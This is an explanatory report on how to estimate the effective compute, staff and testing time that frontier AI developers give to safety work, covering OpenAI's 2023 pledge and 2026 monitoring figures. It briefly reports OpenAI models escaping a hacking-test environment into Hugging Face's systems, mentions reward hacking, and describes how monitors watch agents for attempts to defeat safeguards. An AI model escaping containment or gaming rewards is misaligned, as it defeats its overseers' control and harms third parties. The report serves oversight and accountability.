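# Estimating the effective compute, staff and evaluation time available for AI safety work

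## Nominal and effective capacity

Companies that build advanced AI often describe their safety work by announcing a share of their computing power (OpenAI pledged 20 percent in 2023), a number of staff, or a period of testing before a release. The amount available for safety work is usually smaller than the announced figure. Some of the chips may still be uninstalled, some of the staff may have other duties, and testers may spend part of their time on a version of the model that is never released. Estimating effective capacity means starting with the announced figure and working out how much of the resource can be used for safety work in the period that matters.

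### Chips, people and time

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, California's law on such companies, SB 53, covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A "large" frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million. The research institute Epoch AI tracks the five largest developers, which its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI.

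Compute means computing power. The simplest way to measure it is to count accelerators, the chips such as GPUs and TPUs that train and run AI models, or accelerator-hours, each equal to one accelerator running for one hour. Accelerators differ in speed, so Epoch AI converts them to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's rated number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100, which is 1,979 trillion. By this measure, OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

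Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cautions that a chip's real performance may differ from its peak specification. A more basic problem is that chips of different designs are hard to compare. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* gives the example of a FuriosaAI accelerator that does more computation per unit of data in one operation than an ordinary GPU does. So even a plain count of chips is a rough figure, whatever the chips are used for.

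According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), developers use their accelerators to serve customers, to do capability research (training stronger models and testing better methods), and to do safety research, which aims to make models less likely to cause harm. These uses all compete for the same chips. Gan cites Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that the company directs among its various uses. With such a pool, management can lend a safety team thousands of chips in an afternoon and take them back just as quickly. This flexibility has limits, since Anthropic also warns investors that if its needs change, it may be left with infrastructure that suits them poorly.

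Model evaluation is the testing of a particular model, usually to inform a decision such as whether to release it. Evaluators might check whether a model can help someone attack a computer network, or whether it sabotages work it is supposed to do. Both evaluation and safety research need chips, people and time. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research, including safety research, into stages: researchers choose ideas, design experiments, run them and analyse the results. Running an experiment takes chips, and a large one also takes people who watch for signs of failure. Choosing ideas and analysing results take mostly people. For evaluations, the paper lists the main resources needed as design work, compute and engineering time. Engineering time is needed because testers have to try a model with different scaffolds (the software that lets it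 use tools and act in several steps).

The mix of resources varies a lot from project to project. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports Anthropic's caution that compute is an imperfect measure of safety investment, because some safety research relies more on human expertise than on chips. A team with too few engineers for its accelerators will leave accelerators idle, and the reverse also happens. The binding constraint is the resource that runs out first and so limits how much work gets done.

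### From nominal to effective

Nominal capacity is the resource as the developer announces or lists it, before any deduction. Allocated capacity is the part of it that the developer assigns to safety work for a stated period. Effective capacity is the part of the allocation that can do the intended safety work in that period. The chain fits in one line:

effective capacity = nominal capacity × share allocated × derating factors

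A derating factor is a number between 0 and 1 that accounts for one kind of loss. If a team loses 5 percent of its accelerator-hours to breakdowns, the factor for breakdowns is 0.95. Capacity is also lost while chips wait to be installed. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers worldwide had sold AI chips equivalent to roughly 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. It puts the number in operation at about 16 million if installation takes one quarter of a year, and about 12 million if it takes two. The derating factor for installation is therefore 0.8 or 0.6, depending on the delay, which nobody outside the industry knows exactly.

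Several such factors together do more damage than their sizes suggest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety team has an allocation of 1,000 accelerators:

- 10 percent of them await installation, which leaves 900.
- The working chips stand idle 20 percent of the time, which leaves the equivalent of 720.
- Failed runs waste 15 percent of what remains, which leaves 612.
- The company borrows back 25 percent of that for a product launch, which leaves 459.

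After all four losses, 1,000 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.75 = 459 remain. Although no single loss is larger than a quarter, together they remove more than half of the allocation.

The method works only if each factor applies to what remains after the earlier ones. An estimator who counts uninstalled chips as both "not installed" and "idle" deducts them twice. Errors in the factors also compound, so an estimate of effective capacity should be a range. If each of the four factors above could be 0.05 higher or lower, the result could lie anywhere from about 357 to 581.

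The same chain applies to staff and time, in different units. Staff is measured in full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person's full working time over a stated period, or the same amount of time split among several people. Deductions include ramp-up, the time a new or transferred worker needs to become fully productive. For testing, the starting point is the evaluation window, the calendar time between an evaluator's first access to a model and the decision the evaluation is meant to inform. The end point is effective evaluation days, the working days in that window that testers spend on the model the decision is about.

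The "share allocated" in the formula must be a share of a specified total, a detail that is easily lost when figures are retold. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post of September 2026, included figures on how the company divides its compute. Soni of Reuters, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, wrote that safety work took about 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute during one sampled week in July, and 12 percent in the case of research that AI itself carried out. Ghaffary of Bloomberg, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote that 6 to 12 percent of the company's "computing resources", depending on the type of research, went to "safety monitoring". A reader of the Bloomberg version could easily apply the percentage to all of Anthropic's chips, including those that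 serve customers. The reader might also think the figure covers only monitoring, which checks the behaviour of models while they run, whereas the Reuters version describes safety work in general.

Having effective capacity does not ensure that a team uses it well. Chan and colleagues draw a similar distinction for oversight of AI research, where an organisation may have the expertise and tools to check its systems but fail to do so because of cost or negligence. A safety team can have 459 usable accelerators and use them for a badly chosen experiment.

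### The other meaning of "effective compute"

AI researchers already use "effective compute" in a different sense, to mean raw compute adjusted for better algorithms. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) explains that if each year's new methods reach a fixed level of performance with half the compute of the year before, effective compute doubles every 12 months, even with no new hardware. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) contains an early version of the idea, comparing the cost of training 2018 models with the cost of scaling up 2012 models to match their capabilities.

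*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defines effective compute as the increase in training compute that would match a given model's performance if algorithms had not improved, so any estimate depends on the choice of reference model and performance measure. Estimates of the pace of algorithmic progress have been high. The 2022 work on computer vision found that better algorithms doubled effective compute roughly every nine months, and *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that the compute language models needed to reach a given performance halved roughly every eight months.

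Newer work makes these averages harder to apply to any particular team. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 percent of its extrapolated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 (on a logarithmic scale) to the move from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and to a new balance between model size and training data. How much each change helps depends on how much compute the developer uses. *GATE* (2025), a paper on an economic model of AI automation, acknowledges that a single number hides such differences of scale, but calls effective compute a useful abstraction that major AI labs have adopted in strategic planning.

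Better algorithms raise effective compute above the raw figure, but effective capacity can never exceed nominal capacity. If new methods have halved the compute that a training run needs, the 1,000 accelerators in the example above provide the effective compute of 2,000 using last year's methods. Their effective capacity for safety work is still 459. A company could truthfully report either number, but only the smaller one helps show whether the safety team can finish its experiments.

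Doubling the team's 459 to account for the algorithmic gain would be a mistake in most cases, because the gain describes how little compute a developer needs to train a model to a given score. A team that studies deception in an existing small model may get little or no benefit from it.

### Who needs the estimates

A company's board approves budgets and, in some cases, releases, so it needs to know whether the safety team can finish its work before a launch and, if not, whether to hire, move chips or wait. In Gan's model of a frontier lab, extra safety compute comes either from customers, who lose services, or from capability research, which slows down. The model starts with 50 percent of compute in capability research, 45 percent serving customers and 5 percent in safety, and it counts the whole safety share as safety research. A board that used a nominal share in this calculation would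 overestimate how much safety research it gained from the compute it took from customers or capability research.

Regulators decide what developers must disclose and whether to set minimums. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) explains in *California's SB 53* that the law already requires the companies it covers to adopt written governance frameworks and report safety incidents. Some proposals go further, such as one Gan mentions from the AI Futures Project to set minimum compute shares for safety research. Gan points out that enforcing any allocation requires seeing how a developer uses its compute. Cloud providers can tell whether a customer's chips are training a model or running one, but it is harder to tell safety research from capability research. If a rule set the minimum in nominal terms, a developer could comply by allocating chips that its safety researchers can't use.

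Outside evaluators test models independently of the developer, and they have to judge whether they have enough access to support a finding. Their role may grow, because Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessors, and wants them to monitor figures such as its compute allocation. Chan and colleagues think third parties without such access could still estimate researcher headcount and the distribution of compute from public sources.

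According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At most 27 percent of that went to serving customers, and most of the rest paid for training, research and internal use. Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split, so an investor who worries about a costly safety failure can see how large the compute budget is but cannot tell how secure the safety team's share is.

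Staff have the best view of the gap between what a company announces and what reaches the team, and they decide whether to join, stay or object. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that companies fear their own employees will conclude they are "the bad guys", which would make it harder to hire and keep talent. A California Legislature bill analysis, written before SB 53 passed, describes legal protection for employees who report what they reasonably believe to be false or misleading statements about how a developer manages critical risk. It is uncertain whether an inflated figure for safety compute would qualify, and the answer would probably depend on how far the effective amount fell short.

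### An invented developer

A hypothetical developer with 100,000 accelerators and 3,000 staff announces that "10 percent of our compute, 300 people and four weeks of testing" go to safety.

The invented company is small by current standards. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to the company filing cited in thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

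All three of the invented developer's claims could be true and still leave most of the estimate undetermined. The 10 percent might be a share of all 100,000 accelerators or only of the research compute used for experiments, training and internal development, and it might hold for a year or only a week. The 300 people might all work on safety full time, or they might include engineers who spend one day a week on it and researchers who joined last month. The announcement also doesn't specify which version of the model testers will receive at the start of the four weeks, or whether the company will make its release decision before the four weeks end.

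## Deciding which work counts as safety work

The invented developer's announcement also doesn't define "safety". The company's 10 percent of compute might go to experiments on deceptive models, to software that scans customers' requests for abuse, or to both. An estimator has to choose a definition before counting anything, because that choice can change the total more than breakdowns or idle chips do.

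The amount of research that counts as safety work depends on the definition used. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences. Silva defined safety narrowly, as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. Roytburg and Miller had already classified papers from many of the same conferences under a broader definition that includes robustness and explainability. Of the 1,882 papers in both datasets that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety, Silva's model put only 27 percent in its safety class. It classed most of the others as reliability research or general machine learning.

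The boundary between safety work and other work also has to stay fixed. If a company starts counting information security as safety work between one report and the next, its safety share rises even though it hasn't reallocated any compute. An estimator who draws the boundary after seeing the totals can also choose the result.

### The disputed categories

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, and interpretability research tries to work out how models operate internally. Nearly every definition of safety work includes both, so most disagreements are about borderline cases. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) counts all research on explaining AI systems. Silva counts interpretability work that gives general insight into how models reason, even if it studies toy models, but classifies explanations meant for people affected by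 an AI decision as ethics.

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could, for example, help someone build a biological weapon. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) includes them as safety work, and they account for nine of its 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A sceptic could object that testing a model doesn't make it safer, and that a high score on a hacking test also helps the company sell its coding tools. It seems reasonable to count an evaluation if someone will use the result to decide on safeguards or a release, and to exclude benchmarks run mainly to compare the company with its competitors.

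For work on monitoring running models, it matters whether people are developing a monitor or operating one. ETO includes monitoring and control among its topics, but it counts only research articles. A developer may use much of its monitoring compute for operation, in which a second system continuously reviews what the model does and occasionally raises an alarm.

Information security used to mean mainly keeping outsiders from stealing models. Delaney and colleagues put protection against theft under technical governance, outside the research they surveyed. The category has since grown to include containing the models themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a post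 from the following month, lists security measures as one of three safeguards, alongside monitoring and alignment. These measures include stronger sandboxes for code that models write and more controls to cut risky workloads off from the internet. Such measures are much closer to safety work than protecting the payroll system is, though the same department may do both.

Product safeguards include content filters, moderation and the blocking of abusive accounts. Researchers publish little about them. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found only four papers on moderation and filtering in a database of more than 9,000 papers on generative AI. These safeguards protect people who use the products today, so a definition of safety work that omits them leaves out much of what a company does about present harm. Anthropic's Safeguards and Policy teams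 work with its research teams, so a count of its safety staff depends a good deal on whether those two teams are included.

Policy work needs hardly any chips, so counting it as safety work mainly affects staff figures. Under ETO's rules, public policy research is less likely to count because it mostly tries to change other people's incentives instead of showing how to build a safer system, but Strauss and colleagues include it. Writing a company's own rules for when to halt a training run has a stronger claim to count than lobbying on a bill, because the lobbying may be an attempt to avoid safety obligations.

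### Three tests for borderline work

One way to settle such cases is by purpose, counting work that people do mainly to reduce harm from AI. Another is by function, counting work whose result directly reduces harm or measures the danger, whatever the motive. A commercial test is stricter than either, since it excludes anything a company interested only in profit would do anyway. The table applies all three tests to the same cases, though several of the answers are judgement calls.

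| Work | Purpose test | Function test | Commercial test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a chatbot on human feedback | Fails if the main aim is a more helpful product | Passes: fewer harmful replies | Fails: customers want it |
| Interpretability study of a small model | Passes | Fails for now: no system is safer yet | Passes: little to sell |
| Hacking test before a release | Passes | Passes | Partly: the company wants to know the model's skill |
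| Monitoring the company's own AI agents | Passes | Passes | Partly: a runaway agent is expensive |
| Protecting a model from theft | Fails if the aim is to keep trade secrets | Passes: criminals can't get the model | Fails |
| Filtering abusive requests | Mixed | Passes | Fails: scandals drive customers away |
| Lobbying on an AI bill | Depends on the bill | Fails: no direct effect | Fails |

No case passes all three tests cleanly. A company may protect a dangerous model well against theft for purely selfish reasons, so the work can succeed on result and fail on motive. Interpretability researchers may have the best motives and still go years without producing anything that makes a model safer.

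The purpose of a piece of work is hard to judge from outside. Silva had a language model score how central the safety or ethics concern was to each paper, and a second model scored a sample of the papers. The two agreed 85 percent of the time on whether a paper met the threshold. Most papers met it, so much of that agreement could have been chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was only 0.46. A different correction, less sensitive to lopsided samples, gave 0.79. The models could read each paper's abstract, but an outsider trying to judge what a company's chips are used for has only the company's description, which a manager can rewrite to make the safety figure larger.

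The function of a piece of work is easier to check, but a test based on function lets in too much unless the link to reducing harm has to be direct. A more accurate model makes fewer dangerous mistakes, so a loose version of the test would count all AI research as safety research. ETO therefore requires the work to be "directly and proximately related" to making systems do their job with few bad side effects, and it excludes general gains in accuracy or efficiency.

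The commercial test is the most revealing of the three but the least suitable for counting. Delaney and colleagues looked at three incentives that companies have to do safety research: reputation, regulation and more useful products. They concluded that some areas would probably stay neglected without outside money, including multi-agent safety and "model organisms" (models that researchers make misbehave on purpose in order to study them), which is useful for donors to know. But applying the test requires knowing what a purely commercial version of OpenAI would have done, which nobody can observe, and the answer changes with the law. Now that California requires large developers to have written safety frameworks, the staff who write them would drop out of the count. A company's safety total would also fall if its safety research became profitable, even if the company cut none of it.

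For a resource estimate, then, purpose and function are the workable tests. The commercial one is better as a comment beside the figure.

### Safety work that improves capability

Delaney and colleagues see no clear boundary between safety research and capability research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards answers that human raters prefer. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique, according to Delaney and colleagues, and it also made AI systems more likely to respond helpfully to users. Work on improving human feedback, which includes RLHF, was the largest category in their survey, with 31 of the 80 papers.

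Newer methods still have this overlap. In its August 2026 post, OpenAI wrote that it was applying its core alignment techniques across more stages of training for its most capable models, partly to reduce reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. A model that stops cheating on programming exercises is safer, and it probably also writes programs that work. The compute for that training could therefore count as either safety or capabilities work.

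When a training run includes work added for safety, the fairest method is to count only the extra compute that work required. Counting the whole run would greatly overstate safety compute, since the company needed the run to have a product at all, while counting none of it would leave out what was added for safety. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a run would take 1,000,000 accelerator-hours without any safety component, and that extra training against deception raises this to 1,050,000. The safety compute is 50,000 accelerator-hours, even if the extra training also makes the model more useful. This method requires an estimate of how much compute the run would have used without the safety component, but the engineers who planned the run can often give one.

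Some work has no increment because the safety method is now the company's standard way of training its models. These training runs belong in the capability total, with a note. Silva treated papers similarly, putting general reliability research in its own class so that ordinary reliability improvements wouldn't inflate the safety count.

### OpenAI's 20 percent monitoring overhead

In the same post, OpenAI estimated that its new safety monitoring uses compute equal to "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model, as opposed to adjusting its weights. Reinforcement learning involves a lot of inference because a model has to attempt tasks before it can receive rewards.

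The monitoring starts with small detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute to search the model's actions and available reasoning for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after such activity surfaces. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

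OpenAI requires this for all reinforcement-learning training and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its Sol model. For Astra, a stronger model that was then unreleased, it extended the requirement to all use with tools. The 20 percent figure therefore applies only to these workloads, and OpenAI adds that the overhead varies substantially among them. The post doesn't give the total size of these workloads, so nobody outside OpenAI can convert the percentage into a number of chips.

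*OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) correctly describes the overhead as an addition to the compute used by the monitored work. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* also gives the right base, but in the next sentence describes the overhead as "a fifth of an advanced computing cluster". That would be wrong even if every chip in the cluster ran either monitored inference or the monitoring itself. If the monitored work uses 1,000 accelerators, the monitoring needs another 200, which is a sixth of the 1,200 in use.

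The figure is likely to be smaller still as a share of a whole company's compute. If a company has 100,000 accelerators and 10,000 of them run monitored inference, monitoring would use 2,000, or 2 percent of the total. If 40,000 ran monitored inference, monitoring would use 8,000, or 8 percent.

Monitoring compute is used to generate alerts, and safety researchers can't use it for experiments. If OpenAI runs twice as many agents, it needs about twice as much monitoring, and when it pauses a training run, the monitoring of that run stops too. A company could therefore report a steep rise in "safety compute" just because it was doing more risky work that needs monitoring. The monitoring figure happens to match the 20 percent that OpenAI pledged to safety in 2023, so it is easy to mistake for a research budget. Conflicting press accounts of Anthropic's 6 and 12 percent figures also leave it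 unclear whether those describe research budgets.

Estimates of how quickly a company will learn to build trustworthy models should exclude the resources it spends on monitoring. Monitoring is still valuable, and during a breach a working monitor may do more good than a dozen research papers.

### Measuring safety's share from publications

Companies rarely publish their internal budgets, so several researchers have counted papers instead. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, from 2024, found about 30,000 safety articles between 2017 and 2022, or 2 percent of all AI research. Staff labelled sample articles by hand, and the researchers built a classifier to apply their definition of safety research to English-language AI articles in a very large database. The news site Semafor reported that safety made up 5 percent of AI papers by American authors between 2017 and 2021, and 1 percent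 of those from China. A later update, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, counted about 45,000 safety articles between 2018 and 2023, but the share was still about 2 percent because the rest of AI research had grown too.

Newer studies give higher shares. Silva found that safety rose from 0.5 percent of accepted conference papers in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025, even with a much narrower definition than ETO's. However, Silva and ETO cover different years and different publications, and leading conferences are a small and unusual part of all AI publishing. Strauss and colleagues looked only at generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025 and divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. By that count, safety and reliability made up 16 percent of papers from five large companies and 12 percent of those from six American universities.

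The most direct attempt to compare laboratories is Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (January 2026), which covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. A language model read only the titles and estimated the probability that each item was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve for each company. Safety's share fell over time at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind, where much of the output concerned applications and experimental capabilities.

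These trends are weak evidence about resources. Finke warns that a blog post differs from an entry in a paper index, and that the confidence intervals overlap or nearly do. One reader of the forum version pointed out that the count had missed many safety posts that Anthropic publishes on a separate alignment blog. Another objected that Google DeepMind does a lot of scientific work unrelated to its Gemini models and is free to publish it, which lowers its safety share.

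The more serious objection is that laboratories withhold most of their research on making frontier models more capable. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that publication fell generally between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, and cite reporting that the company may be holding research back for competitive reasons. Selective publication can badly distort estimates of safety's share of research. If a laboratory completes 100 projects, ten of them on safety, and publishes eight of the safety projects and 18 of the other 90, safety makes up 10 percent of its work but 31 percent of its publications.

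Published shares could also understate safety's part in frontier model research. Delaney and colleagues note that companies may keep safety research private too, because publishing it would help competitors or show attackers how to get around a defence. On balance, published shares probably overstate safety's part, but nobody outside the laboratories can say by how much.

Even a complete list of papers would be a poor guide to compute, because a theoretical paper may need no accelerators while a study that trains dozens of models needs many. Operational work also barely appears in publications. Of the 2,182 papers that Silva classified as safety, 18 were mainly about monitoring. Publication counts are useful for spotting neglected topics, but they shouldn't be used in place of a budget.

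### Reporting a narrow and a broad count

No single definition of safety work suits every reader, so a developer should report two counts together. The narrow count covers safety research and dangerous-capability evaluation, where the main purpose is to reduce harm. The broad count adds operational monitoring, product safeguards, security measures that contain models or protect them from theft, and policy work aimed at reducing harm. Neither count includes ordinary office security or general lobbying.

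The narrow figure is the right one for judging whether researchers can finish their experiments, while the broad figure gives a fairer picture of what the company spends to prevent harm. A company that published only the narrow figure would get no credit for catching a rogue agent. If it published only the broad one, growth in monitoring spending could hide cuts to research. The company should list what each figure includes and, if it changes a list, report that year's numbers on both the old and the new basis.

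The invented developer uses half of its "safety compute" for monitoring and half for research and evaluation. Of its 300 "safety staff", 180 do research or evaluation and 120 work on product safeguards, security and policy. All these figures are invented.

| Invented developer | Broad count | Fraction in narrow count | Narrow count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of compute | 10 percent | 0.5 | 5 percent |
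| Staff | 300 people | 0.6 | 180 people |

The two fractions reduce the share allocated to the work in question, before any allowance for losses. They are not derating factors, because the monitoring chips and the policy staff may be working perfectly well.

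## Turning a reported share of compute into an amount

A safety team can't plan experiments from the invented developer's 5 percent for research and evaluation alone. It needs to know how many accelerators it can have and for how long. Working that out is a simple multiplication, but the team has to know what total the 5 percent is a share of.

### Denominator, period and status

An estimator should settle three points before multiplying anything:

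- The denominator may be the whole fleet (every accelerator the company can use, including those that serve customers), the research compute, or a single training run. Ten percent of a run that occupies a fifth of the fleet is 2 percent of the fleet, and only while the run lasts.
- The period may be a week, a quarter or several years. In the scenario that Gan models, compute doubles every six months, so a constant 5 percent for safety means twice as much compute after half a year.
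- The figure may be a promise, a budget or a measurement of use. A promise gives only nominal capacity, while a budget gives allocated capacity, at least until the next budget. Measured use shows what teams ran, so it usually leaves out idle chips already and needs no further deduction for them.

The calculation is then:

safety compute = whole fleet × denominator's share of the fleet × safety's share of the denominator

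If the fleet grows during the period, the estimator converts the share into an amount for each year and adds up the results. The unit is then the accelerator-year, one accelerator available for one year.

The same formula works in dollars, with the company's spending on compute in place of the fleet. Spending is often easier to find, because publicly traded companies have to publish accounts. But it is a less direct measure, because an hour on an old chip usually costs less than an hour on a new one. A team that gets the older hardware therefore has a smaller share of the spending than of the accelerators.

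The choice of denominator can change the percentage a good deal even when nobody moves a chip. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log all their compute in GPU-hours and publish how they divide it, perhaps every two weeks. In their example, 64 percent goes to capability research, 21 percent to serving customers, 4 percent to classifiers that check for misuse, and 4 percent to research with minimal effect on capability. The other 7 percent is idle, which includes spare machines, downtime and new racks that haven't started work. If all the research with minimal effect on capability is safety research, the company could truthfully report any of these figures:

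| Reported figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research as a share of all compute | 4 ÷ 100 | 4 percent |
| Safety research as a share of compute in use | 4 ÷ 93 | 4.3 percent |
| Safety research as a share of research compute | 4 ÷ 68 | 5.9 percent |
| Safety research and misuse classifiers as a share of all compute | 8 ÷ 100 | 8 percent |

A company that wants to look generous will probably prefer one of the last two.

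### The wording of OpenAI's 2023 pledge

The best-known promise of compute for safety work is in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced a team that would try to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this effort. Later in the announcement, it repeated the promise and added "over the next four years".

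"Secured" could mean only the chips OpenAI was already running, or also those it had reserved by contract but not yet received. "To date" seems to fix the denominator at July 2023, so later purchases wouldn't count. But one commentator at the time was fairly sure OpenAI meant 20 percent of all the compute it then expected to have over the next four years.

It is just as unclear how the compute would be spread over the four years. OpenAI could reserve a fifth of its July 2023 chips for safety throughout, or it could hand out that fifth in instalments. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024, Fortune) cites a source who said OpenAI never told the team which it meant. According to this source, the promise might have meant 20 or 5 percent each year. It might also have meant 1 or 2 percent for the first three years and most of the commitment in the fourth.

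These readings give very different amounts when a fleet is growing. For example, a hypothetical company's fleet might be 1 unit in the first year, then 3, 9 and 27 units in the next three, for a total of 40 unit-years of compute.

| Reading of "20 percent" | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total in unit-years | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent of each year's fleet | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 5.4 | 8 | 20 percent |
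| 20 percent of the first year's fleet, held for four years | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2 percent |
| 5 percent of the first year's fleet each year | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 percent |
| 1 percent of the first year's fleet for three years, then 17 percent | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.2 | 0.5 percent |

The largest total is 40 times the smallest. Tripling every year is about the rate at which OpenAI's data-centre capacity grew between 2023 and 2025, according to Epoch AI.

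The most natural reading is probably 20 percent of the first year's fleet, held for four years, because "to date" excludes later chips and "dedicating" suggests that the chips stay with the effort. People who heard only "20 percent" may well have assumed a fifth of OpenAI's compute at any given time, which in this example would be ten times as much.

Epoch AI's estimates allow a rough calculation of the amounts. They put OpenAI's compute at 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, probably more than it was running in July of that year. A fifth of that is 20,000, which would have been only about 1.1 percent of the 1.74 million it had at the end of 2025. Using 20,000 H100-equivalents for four years would total 80,000 H100-equivalent-years, which the end-2025 fleet could supply in about 17 days.

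On this reading, the pledge was a real sacrifice in its first year, when it would have taken a fifth of OpenAI's compute, but two years later it would have taken only a small share. An estimate that gives only the four-year total or only the percentage doesn't show this change. A safety team that receives most of its compute in the fourth year can't use it to study the models that the company builds in the first three.

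### What became of the pledge

About six people familiar with OpenAI's Superalignment team told Kahn that the team never received close to 20 percent of the compute the company had secured by July 2023. The team got its chips through OpenAI's regular budget, which was reassessed every quarter, and the amount it received was far smaller than OpenAI had promised. Researchers at OpenAI could also request "flex" compute, which was extra GPU capacity for new projects between budget meetings. The sources said senior managers routinely rejected the team's flex requests.

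These people spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. The account is still fairly strong evidence, because the sources agreed on the main point and Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, complained publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The sources disagreed on when the trouble started. Five said it got worse after the failed attempt to remove chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, while another said the team had been short of chips from the beginning.

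In December 2023, the team published experiments in which a less powerful model supervised a more powerful one, but a source told Kahn that a lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year into the four-year period, so the sources' account covers only about the first ten months. It shows that OpenAI wasn't reserving 20 percent of the July 2023 compute for the team, but it doesn't rule out 5 percent a year or a plan to deliver most of the compute at the end.

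In 2026, the New Yorker put the amount at 1 to 2 percent, but how much compute that is again depends on what it is a percentage of. If it is a share of OpenAI's fleet at the time, the team may have had a larger share of the original compute. For example, 2 percent of a fleet that has grown two and a half times equals 5 percent of the original fleet. So even this figure leaves open whether OpenAI met the weakest version of its promise during those months, though it is far below the 20 percent that the public heard about.

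In a 2024 letter to US senators, OpenAI wrote that it had committed at least 20 percent of the compute it had secured to AI safety over a multi-year period. It said the commitment was always meant for safety efforts across the company and that it was still upholding the commitment. Critics accused the company of rewriting the promise after breaking it.

The original announcement partly supports OpenAI on this point. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute, so the pledge was never strictly a budget for one team. However, the letter widened the purpose of the compute from "superintelligence alignment" in 2023 to AI safety in general in 2024, which could include content filters and the monitoring of running models. It also changed the period from four years to the vaguer "several".

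With a broad definition of safety and a denominator fixed in July 2023, OpenAI could quite easily meet the pledge before the four years end in July 2027. Nobody outside the company can check whether it has, because OpenAI hasn't published the denominator or a running total of the compute it has delivered.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2026 figures

Unlike OpenAI's pledge, the 6 and 12 percent that Anthropic reported in September 2026 describe a past week. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, the week was 13 to 20 July, and safety accounted for 6 percent of all the compute used for AI research and development and 12 percent of the compute used for AI-driven research, the part that AI systems carry out.

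The two percentages have different denominators, so an estimator shouldn't average them or treat them as the ends of a range. If AI-driven research is a subset of all AI research, it used at most half of the research compute, because at half, the 12 percent of it that went to safety would already account for the whole 6 percent.

Claude led 26 percent of research work in August. If AI-driven research also used 26 percent of research compute, safety would have used (6 − 0.26 × 12) ÷ 0.74, or about 3.9 percent, of the compute in the remaining research. However, the share of compute may be quite different from the share of work.

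Monitoring may be one reason the share is higher in AI-driven research. According to Mint, Anthropic's most-used internal platform ran about 30,000 agents at any one time in August, and an automated monitor checked every action before an agent carried it out. A second system reviewed the agents' activity afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. If Anthropic counts this checking as safety work, some of the 12 percent is monitoring compute.

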